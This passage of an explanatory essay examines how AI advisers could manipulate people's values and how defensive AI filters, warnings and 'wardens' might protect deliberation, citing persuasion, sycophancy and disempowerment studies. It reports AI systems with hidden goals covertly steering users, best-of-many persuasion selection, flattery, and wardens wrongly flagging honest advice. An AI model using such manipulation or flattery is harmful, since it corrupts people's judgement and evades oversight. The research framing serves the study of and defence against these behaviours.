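The argument also assumes that Paul's AI is as capable as the attacker's and knows as much about Paul. Christiano thought the problem might be too hard for civilisation to cope with, though it didn't seem particularly hard in principle. He compared it to computer security. He expected some people to be more careful than others. The most easily manipulated would lose their influence over the future for a while, but he thought many would regain it later, for instance through governments that still cared about their welfare.

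### One letter, two filters

Dai wanted to know what such an AI would say about a message. He imagined an attacker who tells an AI to talk to Paul in the attacker's name, for years if necessary and while trying to avoid suspicion, until Paul adopts some ideology and starts spreading it. He asked how Paul's AI would distinguish this from a normal conversation about right and wrong.

Dai guessed that a filter might model what an uncompromised sender would say and flag anything unlikely. Christiano preferred to look at what a message would do to its reader, without trying to judge whether the sender was malicious.

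Suppose the Marins' son gets a letter from Tom, a friend since school. Tom writes that he has spent a month working on a children's ward, where a child died because the ward lacked a machine that costs less than ten hectares of riverbank. He no longer thinks the Marins should pay for a nature reserve. Everything in the letter is true. Tom may have written it himself, or a rival's AI may have taken over his account and chosen this letter from a thousand drafts.

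A filter that models the sender would probably flag the letter, because Tom has talked about rivers for twenty years and never about hospitals. If he wrote it himself, the filter has penalised him for changing his mind. If the rival's AI chose it, the filter has caught an attack, but the AI can easily adapt by discarding any draft that doesn't sound like Tom and having him shift to hospitals gradually, over a dozen letters.

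Dai thought such a filter could do wider damage. Tom's AI might warn him that his letter would make the son's AI suspicious and more likely to block him, so he might never send it. People's moral progress would then depend on what the filters expected them to say. If the filters were bad, people would struggle to improve them together, because nobody could tell an honest proposal to change a filter from an attack on it.

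A filter might predict that the letter will raise the son's chance of supporting hospitals from 10% to 40%. That prediction could be right whoever wrote the letter, but it doesn't show whether the change is a mistake. Blocking every letter with a large effect would block Tom's best arguments, while blocking only false claims and threats would let the rival's letter through.

It may not matter who sent a single letter if it is true and relevant, but a manipulator can also mislead the son by choosing what he never hears. Suppose half of what Tom would naturally say favours hospitals and half favours rivers, and the rival's AI sends only the half that favours hospitals. Christiano thought a defender would notice after a few messages that the errors kept pushing the same way. If nobody had selected the letters, the chance of ten in a row favouring hospitals would be about one in a thousand.

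But Tom would also write ten letters in favour of hospitals if he had sincerely come to believe in them. The son's AI sees only the letters that arrive, not the drafts a manipulator threw away, so it may be unable to tell manipulation from a strong honest case. Christiano thought this could happen only if the right conclusion depended on something other people knew but the reader and his AI didn't, or if the AI had to defer to a process involving other people. People also most need to hear from each other in those cases.

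Dai was particularly worried about philosophical errors. An attacker could lead Paul to a false moral conclusion through a series of plausible steps, and Paul's AI might not find the mistake unless somebody had worked out which kinds of philosophical reasoning reliably lead to the truth.

Christiano replied that he had been imagining attacks on people going about their ordinary business. He hoped they would put off most moral deliberation until the period of rapid change was over. Until then, they could tell their AI not to treat information from untrusted sources as evidence about what is good. He was less worried that communities would fail to recover their trust in each other later, and more worried that people would keep arguing online and tell their AI not to protect them. Postponing deliberation would make filtering easier during the dangerous years, but the Marins would lose much of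 the time they had set aside for thinking together.

### What counts as leading someone astray?

An AI needs a standard for judging whether a letter harms the son. One possible standard is what he would conclude after his own ideal deliberation, so a letter would be harmful if it moved him away from that conclusion.

If ideal deliberation means thinking alone, this standard can count a good argument as manipulation. The son might think alone for fifty years without considering what happens on a children's ward. He would then learn something from Tom's letter that moved him away from the conclusion he would have reached alone. Christiano suggested that ideal deliberation is more accurately seen as something people do together, and admitted that this makes the standard fuzzier. Somebody would have to decide who takes part, which is difficult because including everyone lets in the rival's adviser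 and including only the family leaves out Tom.

Tarsney (2024), in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, proposes a standard that researchers could at least partly test. He calls a statement manipulative if it tends to move someone's choice further from what they would endorse under "semi-ideal" conditions. Under these conditions, the person has all the relevant information available to humanity as a whole, for example on the public internet, and has had enough time to think about it.

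Tarsney doesn't assume that the person reasons well, because developers or regulators would then have to decide what good reasoning is. For instance, he doesn't want an AI to hide evidence about vaccine side effects to get people to believe, correctly, that vaccines are generally safe.

He defines deception the same way, but for beliefs instead of choices. Suppose the daughter thinks a new hospital has a 30% chance of surviving ten years, but would say 60% under semi-ideal conditions. An article that raises her estimate to 80% isn't deceptive, because it leaves her 20 points from 60% instead of 30. One that raises it to 95% is deceptive, even if every sentence in it is true, because it leaves her 35 points away.

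Other definitions depend on how an AI influences someone or what it gains. Carroll and colleagues say an AI manipulates people if it acts as if it were pursuing an incentive to change them intentionally and covertly. Kenton and colleagues say the person's response must benefit the AI, and the AI must have bypassed the person's rational deliberation, given them a faulty mental state or put them under pressure. Tarsney objects that manipulation can be open, as in advertising, and that people bypass deliberation harmlessly when they simply follow the advice of a trustworthy AI.

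Tarsney's standard deals fairly well with Tom's letter. If the son would support hospitals after studying the evidence about both hospitals and rivers, the letter isn't manipulative, even though it changes what he values and even if the rival sent it. The AI doesn't have to defend his present opinions, because the standard depends on what he would endorse after that study.

It has a problem if Tom has thought of a new argument. The son wouldn't meet that argument under semi-ideal conditions, because it isn't publicly available yet. A letter containing it could therefore count as manipulative until Tom publishes the argument, then become acceptable.

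The result could also depend on what the son reads first. Perhaps he would choose hospitals if he first read about the children's ward and a reserve if he first read about the river, and would endorse his choice either way. His AI could usefully tell him this, but it couldn't use the standard to decide which letters to block.

An AI also can't detect manipulation just by checking whether honest people end up agreeing. Freeborn, Alikhani and Sicilia (2026) explain in *Change My View* that people with different background assumptions can rationally move further apart after seeing the same evidence. Suppose the Marins learn that a hospital charity spends a lot on managers. The daughter thinks hospitals need good management, so she thinks better of the charity, while the son thinks managers waste money, so he thinks worse of it. Freeborn and colleagues argue that effective persuasion in such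 cases requires people's background assumptions to move closer together, and they find support for this in 3,051 debates from an online forum where people invite others to change their minds. To persuade the son, an honest friend would have to discuss his assumptions about managers, but a manipulator would also want to change them.

Dai worried that people would ask AI to guard them against changes in their values before anyone could reliably tell drift from philosophical progress. The AI might then lock in their mistakes.

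### Warnings instead of filters

An AI could let every message through and add a note that points out misleading omissions and supplies missing context, leaving people to judge for themselves. Tarsney calls such AIs "defensive systems". To train one, developers could reward notes that move people towards the conclusions they reach after a long investigation. This training would be expensive, but developers might have to do it only once for each generation of AI.

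Tarsney would also require anyone who publishes AI-generated text to disclose which model wrote it, what instructions it received and its full unedited output. This could settle the case of Tom's letter. The text alone doesn't show whether anyone was trying to manipulate the son, but an instruction to make him give up the reserve would. Honest writers who use AI would lose some privacy. The rule would also be much harder to enforce if anyone could run a powerful model at home, and the rival would have a strong reason to break it.

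The son's AI could instead answer a one-sided letter with the best arguments on the other side. In a related discussion, one participant suggested that an AI might warn its user that a different letter would have convinced them of the opposite. Another replied that people can also fall for bad counterarguments, so reading the ones their own AI found might not be safe. Friends might stop sending arguments because they fear the AI would talk the reader into the opposite view.

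Researchers have begun to build AI that protects its user's reasoning. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* suggests that AI agents could serve as an "epistemic backstop" against some manipulation and deception. Three other papers from 2026 report tests of working systems.

In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) had 488 people ask for advice from an AI that secretly steered them towards something harmful, such as high-risk decisions about money. About half of them saw labels on its manipulative replies and could click on a reply to see the manipulative phrase, the tactic and the hidden aim. People's beliefs moved an average of 15.3 points towards the AI's aim on a 100-point scale without labels, and 3.3 points with them.

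This is a large effect, but the labels came from the manipulator's own plan, which a real defender wouldn't have. Two of the researchers also labelled 100 replies from the text alone. Their agreement with each other was between 0.35 and 0.49, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. An AI classifier's agreement with them was between 0.01 and 0.11. This shows that an AI can produce manipulation that people and another AI can't reliably label. It doesn't refute Christiano's argument, because his defender only has to predict a message's effect, not name the tactic. The study also couldn't test whether such labels would put people off honest advice, because everyone in it talked to a manipulative AI.

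*LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026) tested a defender that saw only the conversation. 120 people talked to an AI about decisions such as whom to hire or which fund to invest in. The AI was sometimes honest and sometimes had a hidden goal. For some participants, a second AI, the "warden", followed the conversation and could send them private advice. The first AI achieved its hidden goal 65.4% of the time without a warden and 30.4% of the time with one.

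The warden also did some harm. When the AI was honest, people with a warden made the appropriate decision 8.6 percentage points less often than people without one. In the hiring task, for example, the warden too often mistook a discussion of the candidates' trade-offs for steering. Some false alarms mattered less, because people who refused an AI access to a whole folder typically offered it the particular files it needed.

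Whether such a warden is worth having depends on how common manipulation is. If these rates held across 1,000 conversations, ten of them manipulative, the warden would prevent three or four bad decisions and spoil about 85 good ones. If all the decisions mattered equally, at least about one conversation in five would have to be manipulative for the warden to do more good than harm. The Marins might still want one for the rare decision that could lose them the port, but they probably wouldn't want it interrupting every talk with a friend.

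Wachowiak and colleagues also ran simulations in which AI systems replaced the human users. A warden no more capable than the AI it protected cut the attacker's success rate from 34.7% to 13.5%, and a warden as capable as the attacker cut it to 10.8%. So a defender may not need to be as capable as its opponent.

Tarsney gives two reasons to expect defenders to have an advantage over attackers. People tend towards what they would believe after informed reflection, so a defender often only needs to give them relevant facts and time. A liar also has to keep a false story consistent. But the second advantage disappears when an attacker uses only carefully selected truths, and Tarsney admits that one or two successful deceptions may do great harm.

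The warden's task was also easier than the one Dai described. The researchers knew which decision was better in each task of the human study, and each conversation lasted at most eleven turns. Dai's attacker can spend years on a moral question that nobody knows how to answer. Wachowiak and colleagues also warn that a warden might be more suspicious of some value systems than others. This would create a new asymmetry by making those values harder to argue for.

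A warning can also change what people do without improving how they think. Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues (2026), in *AI Watchdog*, gave 150 people tasks such as planning a trip with an AI that tried to steer them. Immediate warnings reduced how often people followed its steered recommendations, from 71.7% to 53.7%. Yet 80% of all participants never flagged a manipulative message, and people who received the warnings reported no clear increase in awareness. Requiring a written response to each warning, or briefing people beforehand, produced no statistically significant benefit. Perhaps the warnings just made people more cautious. That caution could save the Marins' money, but it could also make them equally wary of Tom.

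### Limiting who talks to whom

If the Marins deliberated without hearing from anyone outside the family, they wouldn't have to judge individual messages, but they also wouldn't see Tom's letter, even if he had written it himself.

Christiano suggests a less drastic version, in which AI shouldn't treat untrusted information as evidence about what is good. The Marins could read whatever they liked without changing their AI's picture of their values. But if the son then changed his mind for good reasons, the AI might not take him seriously.

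They could also join a community of people they trust, including Tom and the doctor. This keeps much more of the conversation but gives an attacker more ways in. If each of 100 members has a 1% chance a year of falling under someone's influence, there is a 63% chance that at least one will within a year. Other members will trust that person's arguments more than a stranger's. Christiano didn't think anyone should trust people just because they weren't clever enough to manipulate others, since they might have a clever AI adviser.

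An early agreement could allow everyone to keep talking but ban certain methods, such as using AI to pick the message that will work best on a particular person. People could agree on such a ban without settling what ideal deliberation is. But readers can't tell from a message how its author chose it, so the agreement would need something like Tarsney's records of instructions and outputs. The ban would also leave some of the asymmetry, because the case for hospitals would still be easier to make than the case for beetles.

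Christiano expected people to rely on deposits and legal liability as well. Someone who wanted Paul to read a message might have to put up money and lose it if the message caused harm that Paul would recognise on reflection. This can discourage attacks even if defenders usually miss them. Suppose an attack has a 1% chance of winning $500,000, so it is worth $5,000 on average. If the deposit is $100,000 and defenders catch one attack in ten, the attacker loses $10,000 on average, which is more than the attack is worth.

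But if the system wrongly penalises 2% of honest letters, Tom should expect to lose an average of $2,000 per honest letter. He might decide to keep his opinion about hospitals to himself, and if he doesn't have $100,000, he can't write at all. The scheme also needs someone to complain about the harm, and if an attack succeeds completely, Paul won't see anything to complain about.

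## What do experiments show about AI's influence on human judgement?

Most experiments on AI persuasion use roughly the same design. People rate how much they agree with a statement on a scale from 0 to 100, exchange messages with an AI that argues for one side, and then rate the statement again. A control group either has no conversation or chats about an unrelated topic. The AI's effect is the difference between the two groups' average final ratings, in points on the scale.

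*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) is probably the largest study of this kind. In it, 76,977 adults in the UK each talked to one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues, for nine minutes on average. The average version of the AI moved people's views by 9.4 points. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move them by 15.9 points, or by 26.5 among people who disagreed to begin with.

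The study also tested what makes an AI persuasive. Christiano imagined an attacker that drafts a thousand letters and sends the one it expects to work best, and the researchers tried this on a small scale. They trained a model on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. The AI then wrote at least twelve replies at each turn and sent the one predicted to be most persuasive. This added 2.3 points to the effect of two freely available models, but only about 0.6 points to the effect of leading commercial ones, perhaps because their drafts were too alike to leave much choice.

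Knowing details such as the reader's age, party and reasons for their opinion helped surprisingly little, adding only 0.4 points. In their experiment with a protective "warden", Wachowiak and colleagues also found no significant benefit from giving the manipulative AI people's personality scores. But *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) cites a study in which messages matched to people's psychological profiles were significantly more persuasive. A rival could also learn much more about the Marins in six years than the few facts a questionnaire provides.

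The most effective instruction was to give people lots of facts and evidence, which moved them by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the AI was told only to be as persuasive as it could. Framing the argument to suit the listener's moral values worked worse than having no particular strategy.

### AI against skilled people

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI with human persuaders who had good reasons to try hard. Across four experiments, 6,923 people talked by text to a human or to one of six AI models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, without being told which. Three experiments covered British policy questions, and the best human persuaders could win up to £1,000.

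| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the topics and averaged eight hours of paid preparation. Later, 43 of them came back to practise against the AI that had beaten them and to see what it would have written in their place. Their results then improved by one point, which could easily be chance.

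The AI normally wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' speed and length, it no longer did better than the coached debaters, and it made only about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37.

In the strategy-stealing framework, speed is one of the easier advantages to copy. The Marins' son can't write 294 words in a second, but he can use the same model as his sister. He would be at a disadvantage only if he insisted on making his case himself, or if an AI could produce more arguments for his sister's cause than for his.

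In the fourth experiment, each person received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to the charity Save the Children. AI raised the average donation by 21 pence compared with a control conversation, while canvassers from a firm that had fundraised for the charity for seven years raised the average by 7 pence.

### Does persuasion favour the truth?

If true claims were reliably more convincing than false ones, a contest of persuasion would do less damage to the Marins' deliberation, because the side with the better evidence would tend to win.

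In the 2025 study, accuracy mostly fell as persuasiveness rose. One version of GPT-4o was most persuasive when told to use facts and evidence, but only 62% of its claims were accurate under that instruction, compared with 78% under other instructions. In the most persuasive combinations, about 30% of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average.

The falsehoods were not necessarily what persuaded people. Hackenburg and colleagues also told one model to make facts up, and it made more inaccurate claims without becoming more persuasive. It is more likely that an AI is more persuasive when it has a lot to say, and gets more wrong when it tries to say a lot.

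The 2026 experiments support the same conclusion. The number of claims a group of persuaders made predicted its success better than the number of accurate claims did. People were also very bad at noticing inaccuracy. The correlation between the share of a persuader's claims that were false and people's impression that the persuader had lied was 0.05, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect one.

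Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested truth against falsehood more directly in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. They asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then had an AI argue for or against it. The researchers fact-checked the theories themselves and judged about nine in ten to be false.

The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o with its safeguards removed. Belief in a theory fell by 12.1 points when the AI argued against it and rose by 13.6 when the AI argued for it, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The ordinary GPT-4o was about as persuasive in both directions. Truth had one advantage in the first experiment, where 16% of those who heard the case against a theory moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it.

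The researchers then told the AI to use only accurate and truthful arguments. It still lowered belief in a theory by 11.0 points, almost as much as before, but the increase when it argued for a theory fell to 4.6 points. This simple rule therefore gave truth an advantage that it didn't have without the rule.

The remaining 4.6 points matter for the problem of Tom's letter because the AI still made people more inclined to believe things that were mostly untrue, even though only about 6% of its claims for the theories were now clearly false. It presumably did this by choosing which facts to mention.

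Developers can go further and train a model to refuse. One newer model, GPT-5.2, almost entirely refused to promote conspiracy theories. This is reassuring for conspiracy theories, but Hackenburg and colleagues point out that whoever controls the best models could tilt a contest by deciding which positions those models will argue for. A group with an unpopular moral view might then have resources similar to its rivals' but no equivalent strategy, because no leading AI would make its case while its rivals could use AI freely.

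### Can a later correction undo the damage?

After the experiment, Costello and colleagues debriefed everyone the AI had misled, and a second AI rebutted the false claims. In the first experiment, belief fell by 19.2 points, to about 6 points below where it had started.

This is encouraging for repairing deliberation after an attack, but the evidence has two weaknesses. First, the deception may have had a lasting effect. People who had only heard the case against their theory ended 12 points below their starting point, twice as far as those who were misled and then corrected, although the conversations differed too much for a clean comparison. Second, the results would also fit a less encouraging explanation, that people tend to believe whichever AI they talked to last.

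The correction also depended on knowing which claims were false. If the rival's adviser has persuaded the daughter that loyalty to family is a prejudice, there may be no false claim to correct.

Evidence seems to be what makes such corrections work. *Just the Facts* (2026) varied how an AI argued against people's conspiracy beliefs, and the AI did clearly worse when told to avoid evidence and reasoned counterargument. When it was told to give the shortest replies that would still persuade, the conversations were roughly half as long and contained about a third fewer claims, with no clear loss of effect. This complicates the idea that AI persuades by volume, since a smaller number of good points may be enough when the facts support the AI's case.

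### Flattery

An AI can mislead people without having a hidden goal. For example, many chatbots tend to tell users what they want to hear, which researchers call sycophancy.

*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) explains why this could mislead even someone who reasons well. Suppose the daughter thinks there is a 50% chance that her hospital plan is sound, and assumes that an adviser is twice as likely to praise a sound plan as a bad one. One round of praise from the AI should then raise her estimate to 67%, and three independent rounds should raise it to 89%. But if the AI praises every plan, its praise is not evidence, and her estimate should have stayed at 50%. The paper reports that a popular chatbot's ordinary replies had a similar effect on people, making them more confident without bringing them closer to the truth.

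Flattery also affects how people treat each other. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) describes experiments in which people became less willing to resolve a personal conflict after discussing it with a flattering AI. The flattering AI was less likely than a more neutral one to mention the other person or consider their point of view. Yet people trusted it more, thought its answers were better and said they were more likely to use it again. If the Marins' son and daughter each took their quarrel to an AI like this, both would probably feel well advised but end up further from agreement.

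*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports a longer trial, which assigned each of 1,400 American adults a flattering AI, a challenging one, a neutral one or none. Those with an AI had twelve conversations with it over three weeks, mostly about doubtful decisions such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. The flattering AI made dealing with other people feel harder and less satisfying. That is worrying for any plan that relies on people working out what they want by talking to each other.

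People rarely notice flattery as a form of influence. In the experiment by Poonsiriwong and colleagues, people flagged only 4% of flattering messages but followed the AI's suggestion after 77% of them, a higher rate than for any other manipulative tactic.

*Invisible Saboteurs* (2025) compared two chatbots that helped novices solve problems. The less sycophantic one corrected more of the novices' mistaken beliefs, so flattery isn't an unavoidable part of using AI for advice. But developers who train a model on its users' approval will tend to get more flattery, because goals that are easy to measure, like approval, are easier to train for.

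### Handing over judgement

Laboratory studies can't show how often any of this happens in ordinary life. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked at 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic. The researchers used Claude to classify the conversations so that nobody had to read them, and checked a sample of its judgements against human ones.

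The researchers call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that the person's beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements aren't really their own, or their actions don't fit their values. Because they could seldom tell from a transcript what someone truly values, they mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. They looked for conversations in which the AI might distort the user's picture of reality, or in which the user left moral judgements or important personal decisions to the AI.

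Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of distorted beliefs, occurred in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. If these conversations were spread evenly across users, someone who talked to such an AI once a day for thirty years would have about eight of them, but the spread is surely uneven. Moderate or severe cases of any kind occurred in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those about software.

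The AI seldom invented the distorted beliefs. More often it confirmed what the user already suspected, for example that relatives and intelligence agencies were following them. In other conversations it wrote romantic messages that users apparently sent word for word. Some users later regretted sending them, with remarks like "it wasn't me".

Users gave a thumbs-up to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment more often than to conversations in general. The researchers think users may have been bad judges of what helped them, or some people may really want to be told what to do. Deferring to someone isn't harmful in itself, and people often defer to doctors.

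The researchers found signs that users had actually adopted false beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and acted against their own values in 0.018%. The researchers detected no case in which the AI had displaced someone's value judgements.

That last result is only partly reassuring, because the researchers looked for signs such as regret or resentment, and Christiano's Paul would show neither once a manipulator had won him over. They acknowledge that their figures are probably too low for related reasons, since people may never realise what happened or may not return to the AI to complain.

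### Protecting people and helping them think

Simple warnings can help protect people from AI persuasion. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, ran two experiments with 3,208 Americans who talked about politics with an AI that was trying to change their minds. Some first read a few sentences saying that AI can be instructed to persuade and may present only one side. This warning cut the AI's persuasive effect by about half. Also telling people which side the AI would argue for made no significant difference.

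It isn't clear whether the warning made people more discerning or just harder to persuade of anything. In *Just the Facts*, telling people that the AI would try to argue them out of a conspiracy theory didn't detectably weaken its effect. Perhaps people who expect persuasion discount a one-sided political case but still accept good evidence. But the comparison is weak because one warning was that the AI might be selective, and the other was only that it would try to persuade.

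The warden experiment is the most direct test of one AI defending its user against another. The defender, Gemini 2.5 Flash, was a weaker model than the attacker, Gemini 3 Flash. The defender cut the attacker's success rate by 45 percentage points when people chose an investment, but by only 19 points when they chose whom to hire, a reduction that wasn't statistically significant.

People rated the warden's trustworthiness 3.9 out of 5, even though it sometimes turned them against honest advice. In the investment task, it treated an honest adviser's interest in good average returns as a possible trick and encouraged some people's fear of the worst case. A defender that people trust can push them towards its own attitude to risk without anyone intending it.

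AI can also help a group talk. The best-known example is the Habermas Machine, which Tessler and colleagues described in 2024. It takes its name from Jürgen Habermas, a philosopher of public discussion, and works in rounds:

1. Each member of a group writes an opinion on a question.
2. One language model drafts statements that the group might share, and another predicts how strongly each member would endorse them.
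3. The members read the most promising statement and write criticisms.
4. The system revises the statement to take account of them.

In a large British study, 56% of people preferred an AI mediator's statements to those of human mediators. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) reports that the groups also ended up less divided than before, and that members preferred the revised statements to the first ones. The system's first statements weighted majority and minority opinions in proportion to their numbers, but the versions revised in response to criticisms gave the minority more weight. If the son were the only Marin who wanted a reserve, the system's statement would probably still reflect his view.

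*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) describes Volpe's objection that optimising for consensus may conflict with people's freedom to reason things out together. Optimising for consensus also resembles flattery, since the system searches for words that people will approve of. A statement could win everyone's approval by being vague about the farm.

More recent work tries to reduce the effort of deliberation. An AI mediator can combine thousands of opinions, but people still have to read, write and come back as the discussion develops. *Habermolt* (2026) proposes that people delegate deliberation to AI representatives instead. This would save the Marins a lot of time, but their representatives would have to predict what they would say after hearing each other out, and the family would lose the chance to learn from deliberating together.

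### From ten minutes to thirty years

The Marins plan to deliberate for thirty years, so it matters how long these effects last. In the 2025 study, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In the 2026 study, researchers contacted people again five to ten months after their conversations about policy. Among those who replied, AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, while the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero. The effect on donations had also disappeared when researchers checked about four and a half months later.

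On this evidence, one conversation with an AI won't make anyone permanently lose control of their resources. But it might still change how someone votes or whether they sign a contract soon afterwards, and the effect is lasting if that decision can't be reversed.

The theory is about repeated pressure, which hardly anyone has measured. Suppose each conversation moved the daughter permanently by 1.9 points and these shifts simply added up. A rival who talked to her once a month would move her by about 23 points in a year and 684 in thirty years, on a 100-point scale. So the effects can't add up indefinitely, but they could do so for long enough to matter. Or she might get used to the rival's arguments and stop moving after the third conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues list this among the questions for future research.

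Most of the experiments also concern opinions on particular questions, whereas the theory concerns people's basic values. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) comes closer to studying basic values. Researchers randomly assigned people to chatbots that pushed their moral judgements in a chosen direction. The changes were still there after 14 days, and people were largely unaware of them. The paper suggests that AI persuasion may last longer than human persuasion. But the effects on political opinions faded considerably over several months, so two weeks is too short to support much of a conclusion about lasting values.

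These studies also provide little evidence about how ideas spread through a community, because each person usually talks to an AI alone and the researchers record what that person thinks. One encouraging exception comes from Costello and colleagues, who had people write mock social media posts after their conversations. The AI that argued against conspiracy theories greatly improved the posts, while the AI that argued for the theories had little effect on them. If this holds outside the laboratory, false beliefs that people pick up from AI may not spread as far as corrections do.

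The friendly adviser has known the Marins for six years and has their trust, which gives it an advantage over the AI persuaders in the 2026 experiments, which were strangers to the people they talked to. But the Marins can stop reading, while participants in the experiments were paid to sit through the argument.

Christiano's hope depends on a defender that is as capable as the attacker and can predict how a message will affect its reader. The model that picked the best of twelve replies gives this a little support, because a model that can predict which reply will change someone's views could be used to warn the reader as easily as to help the writer. But it predicts only how much people's views will change. Nobody has yet shown that an AI can predict whether people would be glad to have changed their views on a moral question without an agreed answer, after years of contact with someone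 trying to mislead them.

Testing this properly would be hard, because researchers would have to give some people a capable defender, leave others without one, and spend years trying to corrupt the values of both groups. They would also need a way to undo the harm afterwards, as Costello and colleagues did by having an AI rebut every false claim, but by then some participants might not want their old values back.

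## Would protected deliberation reach good conclusions?

Suppose the Marins' AI does everything it should for thirty years. It makes the family rich and protects them from manipulators without cutting them off from honest friends. The Marins could still reason badly and put the whole fortune into something foolish.

Christiano worries about this, although decoupling is his own proposal. He thinks competition is currently an important check on people's deliberation, and he finds it scary to remove. Under perfect decoupling, what people own doesn't depend at all on how well they think, so enormous resources could go to projects that nobody really likes. He gives three examples:

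- Alice doesn't care what happens to her resources and never wants to think about it. Normally she would lose out to people who care more about influencing the future.
- Bob's community has bad habits of reasoning. It keeps getting facts wrong and reaches insane conclusions about how to use its resources. Normally communities with more accurate views would outcompete it.
- Charlie is careless, and over a long enough time is bound to build an unaligned AI or go insane. Normally Charlie would gradually lose influence to more careful people.

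Aligned AI removes the penalty for false beliefs in each case. Bob's community stays rich even if it believes that the moon controls the price of wheat, because the AI that trades its wheat doesn't act on that belief. Everyone else can only wait for the community to "snap out of it", as Christiano puts it.

Christiano doesn't consider competition a robust safeguard, or the best possible one. Careful people could get much of its benefit by looking for choices that would make them lose in open competition, then asking whether they endorse those choices anyway. The Marins might notice that families who spend a third of their income on a river fall behind their neighbours, and decide that the river is worth it. But Christiano fears that most people aren't yet careful enough to do this without being forced to. He is still comfortable with decoupling overall, though he says he has no settled view.

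### Did competition teach people to think?

Dai suggests that deliberation may have progressed this far only because of competition, and that hardly anyone knows how to deliberate well without it. Today's standards of argument and evidence came from the European Enlightenment, and he says they spread largely through conquest, or because other societies adopted them to avoid being conquered or to catch up in living standards.

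He also describes how such standards could decay. People's beliefs are partly signals to others, like their clothes, so standards of reasoning can change as randomly as fashions do. Some groups found especially effective standards by chance, then spread them by competing successfully. Without competition, it is unclear what would correct later changes for the worse.

In a toy model, a hundred towns start out reasoning equally well. In each generation, a random half get one step better and the rest get one step worse. After 25 generations the average is unchanged, although a typical town has drifted about five steps up or down. But if the worse half must copy the better half in every generation, all hundred towns end up 25 steps higher, even though no one knows how to improve reasoning on purpose.

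If the copying then stops, progress stops too, but the average doesn't fall. Dai expects continued deterioration, which also requires that random changes to good standards usually make them worse. This is plausible, since most random changes to a working clock make it worse, but it isn't obvious how strong the effect would be.

Christiano saw the disagreement as one of degree, ranging from an optimistic view in which a few people mess up and competition weeds them out to a pessimistic one in which nearly everyone messes up and progress is impossible without competition. He didn't see much empirical support for widespread permanent backsliding. He considered whether secure property and a comfortable life for everyone would make backsliding worse, since Communist China, for example, may have changed course only because it was failing to solve basic practical problems. But he saw little evidence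 for this, and noted that violence and insecure property play an essential part in many scenarios where societies backslide.

Dai answered that nobody can observe permanent backsliding, because nobody can see the far future. He pointed to what he considered severe backsliding in progress. In policy discussions where he lived, people had begun to weigh arguments partly by the speaker's race and sex. Several people close to him had become certain that the American presidential election had been stolen and that the army or the Supreme Court would step in. One of them, whom Dai had trusted with much of his money, later feared for Dai's life because Dai was going to get a COVID vaccine.

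These are one person's observations from a society with plenty of competition, so they don't show what happens when competition ends. Dai partly blamed cable news and social media, which unintentionally disrupted the old standards. The companies behind them were competing for attention. Competition can therefore damage people's reasoning as well as discipline it, so Dai's argument depends on having the right kind of competition.

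People who shield their deliberation from new technology, as Christiano imagines, might avoid further disruption of this sort. Dai doubted that many would choose to do this, and thought people might never recover from the damage already done.

### What happens to the wish to impress?

Dai also points out that people often think and argue to look intelligent, loyal or rich, which helps them win allies, partners and jobs. He can't tell what will happen to this motive, or to the quality of discussion that depends on it, if AI takes over the struggle for resources. Past deliberation is therefore a poor guide to how well people will deliberate under decoupling.

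The motive could weaken. The Marins' daughter may have read so much about hospitals partly because she wanted a job on a hospital board, and she might not bother if she didn't need a job. The motive could also survive in a worse form, because an AI can earn money for her but can't be admired in her place, so she would still want her friends to think well of her. If her friends value loyalty to their opinions more than accuracy, and mistakes no longer harm any of them, she has good reason to agree with them.

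### Two estimates

In 2021 Dai and Christiano each guessed how much of the future's potential value people will lose by failing to deliberate correctly. Dai guessed "easily >50%". Christiano guessed about 10% from "easy" failures, which the wisest people alive could avoid, and a further 10% from "hard" ones. He thought competitive discipline might halve the easy failures but wouldn't prevent most of the hard ones.

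On Christiano's figures, competition would reduce the total loss from roughly 20% to 15% of the future's value. Giving up competition would therefore lose about 5%, which might be worth accepting to protect deliberation from the damage competition does. If Dai is right, the loss could be far larger.

Both numbers are guesses, and even the lower one is serious. Christiano rated bad deliberation as about as important as AI alignment and guessed that it received between a tenth and a hundredth as much investment. Dai complained that almost nobody was studying how to define manipulation, which standards of reasoning are good, or how to get many people to adopt them. He thought solving those problems might prevent most of the loss, even if philosophers never worked out exactly how philosophical reasoning finds the truth.

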